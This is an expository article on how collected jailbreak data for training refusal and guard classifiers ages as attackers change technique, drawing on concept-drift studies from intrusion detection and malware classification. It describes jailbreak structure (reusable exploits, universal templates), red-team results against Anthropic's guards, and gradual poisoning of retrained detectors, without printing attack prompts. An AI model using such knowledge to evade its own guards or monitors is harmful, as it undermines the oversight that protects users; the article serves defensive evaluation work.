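# How quickly jailbreak training data goes stale as attackers change technique

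## Jailbreaks, safety training and what it means for attack data to go stale

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. Its developer usually trains it to refuse some requests, such as help with building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets the model to do what it was trained to refuse. Developers collect jailbreaks that worked and train the model on them so that similar prompts fail later. Attackers then change technique, and the collection loses some of its value. The faster this happens, the more often a developer has to collect new jailbreaks and train again. People who defend computer networks and look for malicious software have had the same problem for decades and have measured it.

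*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a jailbreak as a transformation $T$ that turns a harmful request the model would refuse, $P_{harm}$, into a new prompt, $P_j = T(P_{harm})$. The attack succeeds if a yes-or-no judge finds that the model's answer fulfils $P_{harm}$. The judge compares the answer with the original request rather than $P_j$ because the new wording can hide the intent.

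Many jailbreaks come apart into two pieces. The payload is the harmful request, and the exploit is the reusable part that defeats the safeguards. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, write a malicious prompt simply as an exploit joined to a payload. In 2023 people traded exploits on a public website as templates, with a blank where the payload goes. An exploit that works with almost any payload makes a universal jailbreak, and this is the kind defenders worry about most, since one person can discover it and thousands can paste it. (Some jailbreaks don't split this way: an attacker can write one for a single request, but then nobody else can reuse it.)

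An attack family is a group of attacks that use the same technique. A variant is a reworded or slightly altered attack from a known family. For example, asking the model to play a character who has no rules is a family, and changing the character's name produces a variant. Researchers divide attacks into families in different ways. Xu and colleagues sort them into seven types, partly by how the attacker produces the prompt, for instance with the help of another language model. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) also uses seven families, but defines them by how the prompt gets past the safeguards, for instance through persuasion or encoding. A persuasive prompt written by a language model could therefore count as new under one scheme and familiar under the other, so any claim that a defence copes with new families depends on the scheme used.

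### Two uses for collected jailbreaks

Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests. The developer continues training the model on chosen examples, including jailbreaks, paired with the refusals it should give. Xu and colleagues find that this is one of the most common defences because the trained model resists a wide range of attacks and costs little extra to run. The drawback is that each model must be trained separately, which requires paying for computing and obtaining good data each time.

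A guard classifier is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as harmful or harmless, so that the system can block the harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developer Anthropic builds its guards. The researchers write rules for permitted and restricted content, and a language model generates example requests and answers from these rules. The researchers then produce more examples by translating the originals, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques. A model also writes new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. Known jailbreaks therefore serve as patterns for new training data as well as being training data themselves. In an automated test on jailbreak attempts held out of training, the guarded system refused over 95%, against 14% for the same model without guards. In *Rapid Response* (2024),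 fine-tuning a guard on a few observed jailbreaks substantially cut the success of further attacks, with a modest rise in refusals of harmless queries.

Developers can update a guard much more often than a large model. Retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, and according to Piet and colleagues, this leaves the refusal training of deployed models months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. A guard is usually smaller than the model it protects. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) protected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with guards whose main stage they trained from the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Replacing a guard also doesn't change the large model's other behaviour.

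A case from the summer of 2026 gives an idea of how quickly a developer can respond to a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company had to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers after the government learned of a way around their safeguards. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) dates the order to June 12 and Fable 5's return to July 1, so the repair took at most nineteen days from the order. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure applies only to a technique that was already known, and doesn't indicate how well the classifier would block the next one.

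### Intrusion detection and malware classification

Intrusion detection means monitoring the events in a computer system or network for signs that somebody is breaking its security rules. This is roughly the definition in *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, a 2007 bulletin from the US standards institute NIST. An intrusion detection system is software that automates this monitoring, either for network traffic or for a single machine. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) distinguishes two strategies. Signature detection looks for patterns of known attacks. It is quick and efficient, but it has trouble with unknown intrusions and its list of patterns needs frequent updates. Anomaly detection treats anything unusual as suspect, so it has a chance of catching new attacks, but an attacker may gradually teach it that the attack is normal.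 Later systems learn from labelled traffic, in which both the attacks and the normal activity change over time as attackers find new weaknesses and ordinary users change their habits.

Malware classification is the corresponding task for programs. A classifier receives measured properties of a program, such as the system functions it calls, and decides whether the program is malicious or which malware family it belongs to. *FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) cites an industry figure of more than 300,000 Windows malware detections a day, so experts can examine only a small part by hand. The paper distinguishes the arrival of entirely new families from changes within known ones, which is close to the distinction between a new attack family and a variant in jailbreaks. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) points out that malware writers earn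 money when their programs go undetected, so they keep disguising old programs and developing new methods.

### Concept drift

Both fields call the underlying problem concept drift: change over time in the data a classifier meets, or in how that data relates to the correct labels. Write $X$ for an input, $Y$ for its correct label and $P_t(X,Y)$ for the probability of meeting that input with that label at time $t$. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, define drift as a change in this joint distribution,

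$$P_t(X,Y) \neq P_{t+1}(X,Y).$$

Since $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$, the change can come from either factor or both. When $P(X)$ changes, users send new kinds of prompts, but the right label for each prompt stays the same. When $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, the labelling rule changes, so the same prompt now deserves a different label. A developer who tightens its policy on chemistry questions changes the labelling rule immediately. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) uses the usual names, virtual drift for the first kind of change and real drift for the second. In practice it is very hard to tell how much each contributes to a classifier's error, and Barbero and colleagues follow the custom in security research of calling both concept drift.

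For jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues assume that the labelling rule stays fixed, so a prompt that is malicious today will still be malicious next year and only the mix of prompts changes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) write in *Continual Learning with Strategic Selection and Forgetting for Network Intrusion Detection* that this kind of change, called virtual drift, leaves performance unaffected. I think that can be right only for a classifier that has already learned the correct label for every possible input.

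A real classifier learns from a limited sample, which contains few or no examples resembling new exploits. Piet and colleagues found that a detector trained once missed a growing share of jailbreaks over ten months of dated data, even though the labelling rule stayed the same.

Whether the labelling rule is fixed also depends on what the classifier receives as input. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family that is identical to harmless apps in the properties the classifier receives. The labelling rule has changed for that classifier, because the same properties used to mean "harmless". A guard that receives only the model's answer has the same weakness, since the same answer can be harmless after one prompt and harmful after another. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that exploited this in Anthropic's earlier guards, and switched to a classifier that receives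 both the prompt and the answer. More training data of the old kind cannot help a classifier separate identical inputs.

Drift can also be abrupt, gradual or recurring, and *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) treats abrupt drift as the easiest to detect. A new jailbreak family that spreads online within days would be abrupt drift, and a slow accumulation of variants would be gradual. A drop in the classifier's accuracy can reveal either kind, but measuring it requires correct labels for the new data, which malware defenders generally lack.

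### Detection, false alarms and over-refusal

The detection rate, also called the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful answer. Over-refusal occurs when a model or its guard refuses or blocks harmless requests.

Detection rate and attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because a jailbreak that the guard misses may still fail if the model refuses or gives an answer too poor to be useful. The attack success rate also depends on the judge's threshold for harm. Cunningham and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it earns at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. Xu and colleagues object to relying on the attack success rate alone, since an attack can score well but not work consistently.

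A guard's false positive rate has to be tiny because nearly all prompts are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 1,000 of which are jailbreaks, and its guard catches every jailbreak.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 91% |

A guard that is wrong about only one harmless prompt in a hundred thus produces ten false alarms for every real one. Axelsson worked this out for intrusion detection with Bayes' theorem. With $I$ for an intrusion and $A$ for an alarm,

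$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}.$$

Axelsson's hypothetical network logs a million records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records means only about two-thirds of its alarms are real. That share falls to 58% if the detection rate drops to 70%, but to around 2% if the false positive rate instead rises to one in a thousand.

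In Axelsson's setting, false alarms lead a security officer to stop believing the alarms. When a guard blocks automatically, they stop users from getting answers to harmless requests. Anthropic's guards of early 2025 raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests, and Cunningham and colleagues write that this limited their use in practice. The newer system flags 0.05% of requests, or 500 per million, including those it flags correctly.

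False alarms limit how a developer can respond to ageing data. A guard gives each input a score and flags those above a threshold, which developers commonly set according to how many false alarms they will tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set theirs in testing so that the guard flagged 0.1% of a public collection of real chatbot conversations. As attacks change, the guard catches a smaller share of them at that threshold. Lowering the threshold would recover some of the missed attacks, but it would also flag more harmless users' inputs.

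### Three meanings of "stale"

Attack data can go stale in the sense that a classifier trained on it misses later attacks. Malware researchers have studied this sense most. They measure it with dated splits, in which all training data is older than all test data, and with area under time, an average of performance over successive test periods. The drop in performance depends on how much the new attacks differ from the old ones and how much of the old attacks' wording the classifier memorised.

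The collected attacks may also stop working on newer models, even when no classifier is involved, because a retrained or replaced model can refuse prompts that the old one answered. Some exploits should last longer than others. Xu and colleagues describe attacks that rely on quirks of a particular model, such as poor handling of certain languages, and these will probably stop working when the developer fixes the quirk. Other attacks rely on models' general tendency to be helpful and follow instructions, which no developer wants to remove.

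Finally, a test set built from old attacks may stop predicting real robustness. Anthropic's guards scored over 95% on held-out jailbreak attempts in early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues later had human attackers test a system of the same general design, and the attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries. Four of the resulting jailbreaks got answers to every target question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's, after an average of 27 hours' work each. The two tests are not directly comparable, since a person with days to spare is harder to defend against than a fixed list of prompts. But this is also the weakness of a fixed list, because its score covers only the attacks on it and real attackers can try others.

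Attacks, training data and test sets can go stale at different speeds. Suppose a developer trains a model to resist one popular exploit, and the exploit stops working on that model within a day of release. The example can remain useful training data long afterward, because a guard trained on it may still catch variants that work on other models. If attackers instead switch to a new family of attacks, the guard can start missing attacks immediately, even though every old exploit still works on an unguarded model. A test set can go stale sooner than either if the developer trains on its contents, because the score then rises while attacks outside the set may succeed as often as before.

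## How security researchers measure the ageing of attack data

Researchers usually test a classifier by shuffling a labelled collection, training on most of it and testing on the rest. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the collection at random into ten parts and test on each part after training on the other nine. This works if future inputs will resemble the collection. But attack collections are full of near-copies, and shuffling puts them in both the training and test data. Even in a family of only five variants, a given variant has no relative in the training data only if the other four land in the same tenth as it does, which happens about once in 10,000 times. Almost every test attack therefore closely resembles something in the training data. A deployed classifier also meets families that did not exist when the developer collected the data, but a shuffled test includes almost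 no families that are missing from the training data.

### TESSERACT and the dated split

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much the ageing of attack data matters for Android malware detection, where published scores had reached 0.99 out of 1. They gathered 129,728 apps dated from January 2014 to December 2016, about 10% of them malware. They labelled an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as harmless if none did, and left out apps flagged by one to three engines. They trained on the 2014 apps and tested on those from 2015 and 2016.

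The researchers began with two well-known classifiers. Drebin is a linear classifier whose input is a long list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether an app requests a particular permission or contains a particular web address. MaMaDroid uses patterns in how an app's functions call one another.

The score is F1, which combines two quantities. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged apps that really are malware. Recall, $R$, is another name for the detection rate. F1 is their harmonic mean,

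$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which stays low if either one is low. When malware is rare, a classifier therefore can't score well by flagging everything or by flagging only the few most obvious cases.

| How the researchers split the apps | F1, Drebin | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ten-fold | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training apps newer than test apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
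| Dated split | 0.58 | 0.32 |

One of the three conditions that Pendlebury and colleagues set for a realistic test is that all training data must be older than all test data. The table shows that testing on older malware also inflates scores, probably because training on one variant of an old family is enough to catch many of the others.

The harmless and malicious samples must also come from the same period. Otherwise the classifier can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for instance based on system functions that did not exist when the malware was written. A guard tested on jailbreaks from 2023 and harmless prompts from 2026 could likewise score well by telling old prompts from new ones.

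The test data must contain a realistic share of attacks. When 90% of the apps in both the training and test data are malware, splitting the data by date gives F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.96, which show almost no ageing. Those scores mean very little, because a program that calls every app malware would get 0.95 on the same test.

This last condition makes F1 scores hard to apply to jailbreaks. Suppose a detector catches half of all attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. If attacks make up 10% of the inputs, its F1 is 0.63. If they make up 0.1%, the same detector's F1 is 0.09. Fixing the false positive rate and tracking the detection rate over time is more informative for guards.

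The fall from 0.91 to 0.58 may not be entirely due to ageing. In the dated split, the classifiers learned from roughly 58,000 apps, against about 117,000 in each round of the random test, and a smaller training set can lower the score by itself. A dated split also mixes new families with new variants of old ones. (Researchers who study network traffic separate the two by removing whole families from the training data.)

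Information about the future can also leak into a test through the detector's settings. If researchers choose the alarm threshold that performs best on the test period, they use knowledge that no defender would have in advance. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, where they retested intrusion detectors that analyse records of which programs started which processes and opened which files. They set each threshold at the highest score that any harmless example received in a separate validation set.

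They also tested a very simple baseline, a list of the program names and file paths that occurred in training. On all four main datasets, it matched or beat their selected learned detectors on key measures at the chosen threshold. A good score on a dated test may therefore mean only that the test attacks were conspicuous, and a simple baseline is an easy way to check. For jailbreaks, that baseline could be a list of known phrases.

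### Area under time

A single F1 score for two years of test data doesn't reveal when the classifier got worse. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore compute the score separately for each month and average the months with the trapezoidal rule. They call the result area under time:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{s_1}{2} + s_2 + s_3 + \dots + s_{N-1} + \frac{s_N}{2}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of test periods and $s_k$ is the classifier's score, such as F1, in period $k$. The result is the same as averaging the scores for each pair of neighbouring periods, then taking the mean of those averages. A classifier that is perfect in every period gets 1. For this comparison the researchers added a third classifier, a deep neural network that uses the same input properties as Drebin.

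| Area under time, 24 months | F1 | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Deep neural network | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The three classifiers had almost the same precision and were usually right when they raised an alarm. They differed almost entirely in detection rate, missing between about half and four-fifths of the new malware. A defender who reviews only alarms would have trouble noticing the misses, because most of the alarms are still correct.

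The ranking of the three detectors also changed. MaMaDroid had the best published score, but that score came from a collection that was 86% malware. With a realistic share of malware and a random split, Drebin and the neural network scored about the same. With a split by date, the neural network did best over the two years, although Drebin did better for the first few months.

Pendlebury and colleagues offer tentative reasons why some malware classifiers age faster than others. The call patterns that MaMaDroid learns may go out of date quickly. A linear classifier like Drebin tends to rely heavily on the few properties that worked best on its training data, while a neural network combines properties into more general ones. If this is right, two guards trained on the same jailbreaks could age at quite different speeds, and a test that shuffles old and new attacks together would not show which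 will last longer.

Because area under time is an average, it doesn't show whether a classifier's performance is falling, steady or rising. For example, a classifier with monthly scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 would have neighbouring-month averages of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and the mean of those is an area under time of 0.70. A classifier that scored 0.70 every month would get the same result, as would one with the first classifier's scores in reverse order. A developer deciding when to retrain needs to know which of these cases applies.

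One fix is to report the slope as well, as Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) do in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*. They compute the change in F1 per month between every pair of months and report the median. This gives a loss of about 14 percentage points a month for the invented classifier and zero for the constant one. A single bad month has little effect on the median.

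On Android apps from 2021 to 2024, every malware-detection method tested lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month, even with monthly retraining on 400 newly labelled apps. On three older collections, the five methods tested declined slowly, stayed level or improved. The speed of ageing therefore depends on both the classifier and the data, so no single rate applies to malware, let alone to jailbreaks.

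### What new labels buy

Pendlebury and colleagues also compared ways to slow the decline. The most thorough is to label every new app each month and retrain on all of them. In active learning, people label only the few new apps that should improve the classifier the most. The researchers used a common rule and picked the apps whose predicted probability of being malware was closest to 50%. A third option, rejection, involves no retraining. The classifier leaves uncertain apps unclassified, and they are quarantined until somebody inspects them.

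| Remedy | Apps labelled over 24 months | Area under time (F1), Drebin | Area under time (F1), MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Label 1% each month | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Label 5% each month | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Label 25% each month | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Label everything | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Rejection | 0 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The first 709 labels raised Drebin's score by 13 points, and the remaining 71,000 or so raised it by only 11 more. This is encouraging for anyone who labels jailbreaks by hand, because a small, regular supply of recent examples recovers much of the loss.

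Rejection helped Drebin but quarantined 10,283 apps. It made MaMaDroid slightly worse and quarantined 3,595 apps. Rejection only works if the classifier is less certain when it is wrong, and MaMaDroid was apparently no less certain about its mistakes.

The researchers could also improve results without new data by changing the mix of the old data. Raising the share of malware in training from 10% to 50% lifted MaMaDroid's score from 0.32 to 0.53. But the number of harmless apps it flagged rose from 274 to 4,160, or from roughly 0.4% to 6% of all harmless apps. That rate would be too high for a guard that must keep false alarms far below 1%.

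### Four years instead of two

In the extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) doubled the collection to 259,230 apps and the test period to four years. They dropped MaMaDroid because of its weak results and kept the other two classifiers, again trained only on 2014. Random splits gave F1 scores of 0.85 for Drebin and 0.84 for the neural network. Area under time over 48 months was 0.50 and 0.49, respectively.

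The neural network no longer had an advantage. It had been ahead mainly in the second year, which was when the original test ended. The ranking of classifiers by how well they age can evidently depend on when the test ends.

The extended version also reports area under time for shorter windows, which partly solves the problem of averaging. Year by year, Drebin scored 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39. In three-month windows its scores are more uneven, starting at 0.75, dropping to 0.31 at the beginning of the third year, climbing back to 0.55 late in the fourth and ending at 0.14. Old training data can regain some of its value for a while, perhaps because older kinds of malware become common again, so a developer should be careful about drawing a smooth curve through two or three measurements.

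These windows also help separate ageing from the other effects of a dated split. Drebin was already 10 points below its random-split score in the first three months, too soon for much ageing. The smaller training set and the absence of close relatives probably account for much of that gap. The score then fell over time from 0.75 to between 0.3 and 0.5, while the training set stayed the same.

Kan and colleagues then repeated the test on other kinds of files. A classifier of Windows programs, trained on three months of data from 2017, had an area under time of 0.80 over the next 21 months. Most of the decline came at the start of 2018, when the makers of the dataset had deliberately included malware that was harder to detect. A classifier of PDF files scored 0.97 over ten weeks and hardly declined, though ten weeks may be too short to see a decline. The researchers suggest that Windows and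 PDF malware changes more slowly than Android malware because the platforms change more slowly. Chatbots change quickly, so jailbreaks might be closer to the Android case, but this is a guess from analogy.

Labelling also helped over four years. With 1% of apps labelled each month, Drebin's score rose from 0.50 to 0.63 and the neural network's from 0.49 to 0.65. Labelling all 201,490 test apps raised the scores to 0.79 and 0.82. These are still a little below the random-split scores, presumably because some of each month's malware is unlike anything from earlier months.

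### Noticing drift before the labels arrive

All of these scores need labels, which defenders get late or never. Antivirus verdicts on a new app take about a year to settle, according to earlier work that Pendlebury and colleagues rely on. *Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) estimates that labelling 0.01% of a stream of more than a million web samples a day would take analysts eight hours. Researchers have therefore looked for earlier warning signs.

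The most direct sign of ageing is a change in the classifier's error rate. A widely used test called ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and compares the older part with the newer part. If their error rates differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part and reports drift. Alqahtani (2024), in *An incremental hybrid adaptive network-based IDS in Software Defined Networks*, built seven tests of this type into an intrusion detector, one at a time. On a dataset of stealthy network attacks, the detector reached an F1 between 0.98 and 0.99 with each of them, but only 0.82 with a test that only compares distributions.

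The comparison is somewhat unfair, because an error-rate test needs the correct label for each input and the distribution test does not. Those labels often come from alarms that somebody has reviewed or damage that somebody has noticed. If the detector misses an attack and nobody notices, the attack is not counted as an error, so the test can fail to show a change while the detector misses more and more attacks.

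#### Distances between distributions

In a second approach, which needs no labels, the defender compares recent inputs with the training data and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. One such method, the kdq-tree, divides the space of possible inputs into cells and checks whether the recent inputs are spread across them in the same proportions as the training data. It can also indicate where the change occurred, but Alqahtani notes that such methods take a lot of computing.

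A distance test on all traffic tends to flag changes in ordinary use and miss changes in attacks, because most inputs are harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak and attackers replace every technique they use, at most 0.1% of the overall distribution moves. A new school term or a popular new product feature could easily move it more. The test also cannot detect a change in the labelling rule if the inputs stay the same.

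With some labels for new data, researchers can measure more directly whether the link between a program's properties and its being malware has changed. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) first identifies the properties significantly associated with malware or with harmless programs in the training data. It then computes what share of the properties significant in the next month's or quarter's data are associated with the same class as in training. A low share means that the classifier relies on outdated cues. The measure does not depend on any particular classifier, but it requires labels for the new period, so it is more useful for explaining a decline in performance than for warning of one.

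Attackers can also manipulate the drift test. Kuppa and Le-Khac consider an intruder who alters the readings of industrial sensors a little at a time, so that neither the intrusion detector nor the drift detector reacts and the system learns the altered readings as normal. To make this harder, their detector compares each new sample with both individual examples and whole classes. A guard that a developer regularly retrains on user traffic would be vulnerable to the same gradual manipulation.

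#### Conformal methods

Conformal methods judge each decision separately. Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) introduced the approach to malware in *Transcend*, and Barbero and colleagues later revised it. The method starts with a nonconformity score, $\alpha$, which measures how unusual an example is for a given class. For a linear classifier, an example is more unusual the closer it is to the boundary between the classes. When a new input $z^*$ arrives and the classifier assigns it to a class, the method compares its score with the scores $S$ of earlier examples of that class:

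$$p_{z^*} = \frac{|\{\alpha \in S : \alpha \ge \alpha_{z^*}\}|}{|S|}$$

This p-value, also called credibility, is the share of earlier examples that are at least as unusual as the new one. Suppose the classifier calls a new app harmless, but only 4 of 200 earlier harmless apps were as unusual. The credibility is then 0.02, and if the threshold for harmless apps is 0.05, the system rejects the decision and quarantines the app. The developer sets the thresholds beforehand on labelled data, but needs no labels for the new inputs. A rising share of rejections is a sign of drift.

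Barbero and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next 48 months. The area under time for F1 was between 0.44 and 0.48 when the system rejected no decisions. With rejection, it rose to between 0.76 and 0.95 on the decisions the system kept, depending on the version of the method. Using the classifier's own probabilities to choose which decisions to reject was far less useful, with scores between 0.39 and 0.53.

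The drawback was that the number of apps quarantined each day rose every year. The researchers had set the thresholds for about 20 rejections a day, but the average was 26. They also found that the original test of Transcend had been too easy, because it simulated drift by joining two separate datasets that differed from each other much more than one year's apps differ from the next.

Conformal methods can also miss new attacks. If they measure distance from the decision boundary, a new attack that lands deep among the harmless examples looks typical, and the system accepts it. Herzog and colleagues found many such confident errors in the apps from 2021 to 2024. They tested sixteen combinations of classifier and confidence score, and none placed more than 31% of a month's errors among its 400 least certain decisions. Picking 400 decisions at random would have found 12%. One method scored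 confidence by distance from the centre of each class, and its most confident 1% of decisions were wrong 17% of the time, about twice the typical error rate.

The revised version of Transcend still raised F1 on the accepted apps by 6 to 7 points in this test, using thresholds that Herzog and colleagues set without labels. But the underlying classifiers kept declining at about the same rate as before, and the warning signal weakened too. With the neural network, the chance that a wrong decision looked less certain than a correct one fell from 71% in the first six months to about 60% in the last six, where 50% would be guessing. A developer who used the same kind of signal on a guard would need to check the signal against fresh labels from time to time.

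## How fast intrusion and malware detectors lose accuracy

When data is split by date, the test set mixes reworded old attacks with new kinds of attack, so you can't tell from a falling score which of the two the detector is missing. Network researchers have scored old and new attacks separately since 1998, when the US military research agency DARPA sponsored a large comparison of intrusion detection systems. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which organised the comparison, kept some kinds of attack out of the training data and used them only in the test.

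### Old and new attacks in the DARPA evaluations

In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lippmann, Fried and colleagues describe a test network that imitated a small Air Force base. Recordings of a real base would have exposed private information, so the team wrote software that behaved like hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers. Six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled, then ran them on two weeks of unlabelled traffic containing 120 attacks.

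The attacks fell into four categories. Probes scan a network for weak points, and denial-of-service attacks overload or crash a machine. Remote-to-local attacks give an outsider access to a machine, and user-to-root attacks give someone with an ordinary account full control of the machine.

The organisers compared detection rates at 10 false alarms a day. With about 66,000 normal sessions a day, that is a false positive rate of roughly 0.015%, which is in the range that a guard classifier needs. The best systems detected 63% to 93% of old attacks, depending on the category, but fewer than 25% of new denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks. They detected new probes and user-to-root attacks about as well as old ones.

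Lippmann and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the new attacks resembled the old ones. The new probes used the same protocols as the old ones, and most still contacted more than a hundred addresses or ports in a short time. The new user-to-root attacks exploited different weaknesses, but many ended in the same visible way, with an interactive session that had full privileges. The new remote-to-local attacks, by contrast, used different network services and mechanisms. A detector can therefore recognize a new attack if it leaves traces like those of older attacks in the data the detector receives.

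The systems missed some obvious attacks. One sent about 10,000 identical emails to a single user within a few seconds, and almost every system labelled it as normal traffic. The three best systems completely missed nine types of attack, including all four that the organisers had invented for the evaluation.

Some systems also missed variants of known attacks, such as those that downloaded smaller files or scanned more slowly. On average, though, the systems were as good at detecting deliberately stealthy attacks as ordinary ones, partly because the training data included examples of stealth. They often missed commands disguised in ways that were absent from the training data.

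The organisers repeated the exercise in 1999 with eight research groups, more new attacks and a Windows machine among the targets. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that the average detection rate was 72% for old attacks and 19% for new ones, again at 10 false alarms a day. Even the 19% is generous, because it comes from the best system in each category and the organisers scored each system only on attacks it was designed to detect. It is also imprecise, because it is based on 45 new attacks, only four of which were probes.

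The participants examined why their systems had missed attacks. Some rules were too narrow; several systems, for example, raised an alarm only when a scan exceeded a certain speed, so they missed slow scans that gave the attacker much the same information. Other systems did not monitor the protocol the attack used, so no amount of training on the remaining traffic would have helped them.

A later analysis found that rules written for the specific attacks would have caught all but two types of Windows attack, with far fewer than 10 false alarms a day. The systems had missed many of these attacks because their developers had little experience with Windows attacks and Windows records.

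### The KDD Cup data and its critics

Most researchers know the DARPA data through the 1999 KDD Cup, a contest whose organisers converted the 1998 traffic into records, each summarising one connection. There were about five million records for training and two million for testing. UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning* lists 24 types of attack in the training data and 14 more that occur only in the test data. It also reports that some experts believe most novel attacks are variants of known ones, so the signatures of known attacks may be enough to catch them.

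*Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest* (Elkan, 1999) reports counts of the winning classifier's right and wrong answers on a test set of 311,029 records. The last two columns below use those counts to give the share of attacks that a classifier flagged as any kind of attack. The simple classifier gives each record the label of the most similar training record.

| Category | Share of training records | Share of test records | Detection rate, winner | Detection rate, simple classifier |
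|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 79.24% | 73.90% | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| Probe | 0.83% | 1.34% | 87.7% | 83.3% |
| User-to-root | 0.01% | 0.07% | 26.3% | 8.3% |
| Remote-to-local | 0.23% | 5.20% | 10.3% | 2.5% |

The winner detected 92% of all attacks at a false positive rate of 0.5%, but denial-of-service records made up 92% of the attacks in the test. It missed nine out of ten remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider breaks into a machine.

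These results don't separate old attack types from new ones. Remote-to-local attacks were also over twenty times as common in the test data as in the training data, so it's unclear how much of the failure came from new techniques and how much from having few training examples. A collection of jailbreaks could have the same problem if one popular exploit supplied most of the prompts.

Duplicate records are the best-known flaw in the data. Elkan counted only 77,291 distinct records in the test set. According to IEEE, removing the duplicates eliminated more than 93% of the attack records in the training data. The German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE notes that duplicates bias a classifier towards the most frequent records and then raise the biased classifier's test score. *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, by Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, proposed a replacement, NSL-KDD,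 made up of selected records from the original. Its traffic therefore also dates from 1998, and Zhang and colleagues were still using it a quarter of a century later to test a method of continual retraining.

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh argued that some of the DARPA evaluations' methods were questionable and may have biased the results, and that the organisers had published little about how they validated their test data. These criticisms matter most for the false alarm rates. Lippmann and colleagues themselves attributed the low rates of 1999 partly to light, fairly steady traffic. On a busier and more varied network, a system would have to raise its alarm threshold to stay below 10 false alarms a day, and it would then miss more attacks.

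That problem probably raised the detection rates for both old and new attacks, so it doesn't explain why the rate for new attacks was so much lower. The size of the gap, however, depends on which new attacks the organisers chose. The 19% is good evidence that detectors of the time had trouble with unfamiliar attacks, but it's a poor estimate of how often the next real attack would have succeeded.

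### Why learned detectors find familiar attacks

Many of the DARPA systems relied on hand-written rules, but machine learning often does no better on new attacks. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained the reasons in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on why anomaly detection worked well in research but was rare in real networks.

Their argument starts with applications where machine learning had succeeded, such as spam filters and product recommendations. In these, the program has many examples of each class it must recognise and assigns a new item to the class it most resembles. A detector meant to find new attacks has plenty of normal traffic to learn from but no examples of those attacks, so it has to treat anything unlike its normal examples as an attack. This is the "closed world" of the title, and it doesn't fit real networks, where harmless traffic varies enormously and keeps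 producing things that nobody has seen before. Mistakes also matter more than in product recommendation, because an analyst may spend hours on a false alarm, while a bad book recommendation does almost no harm.

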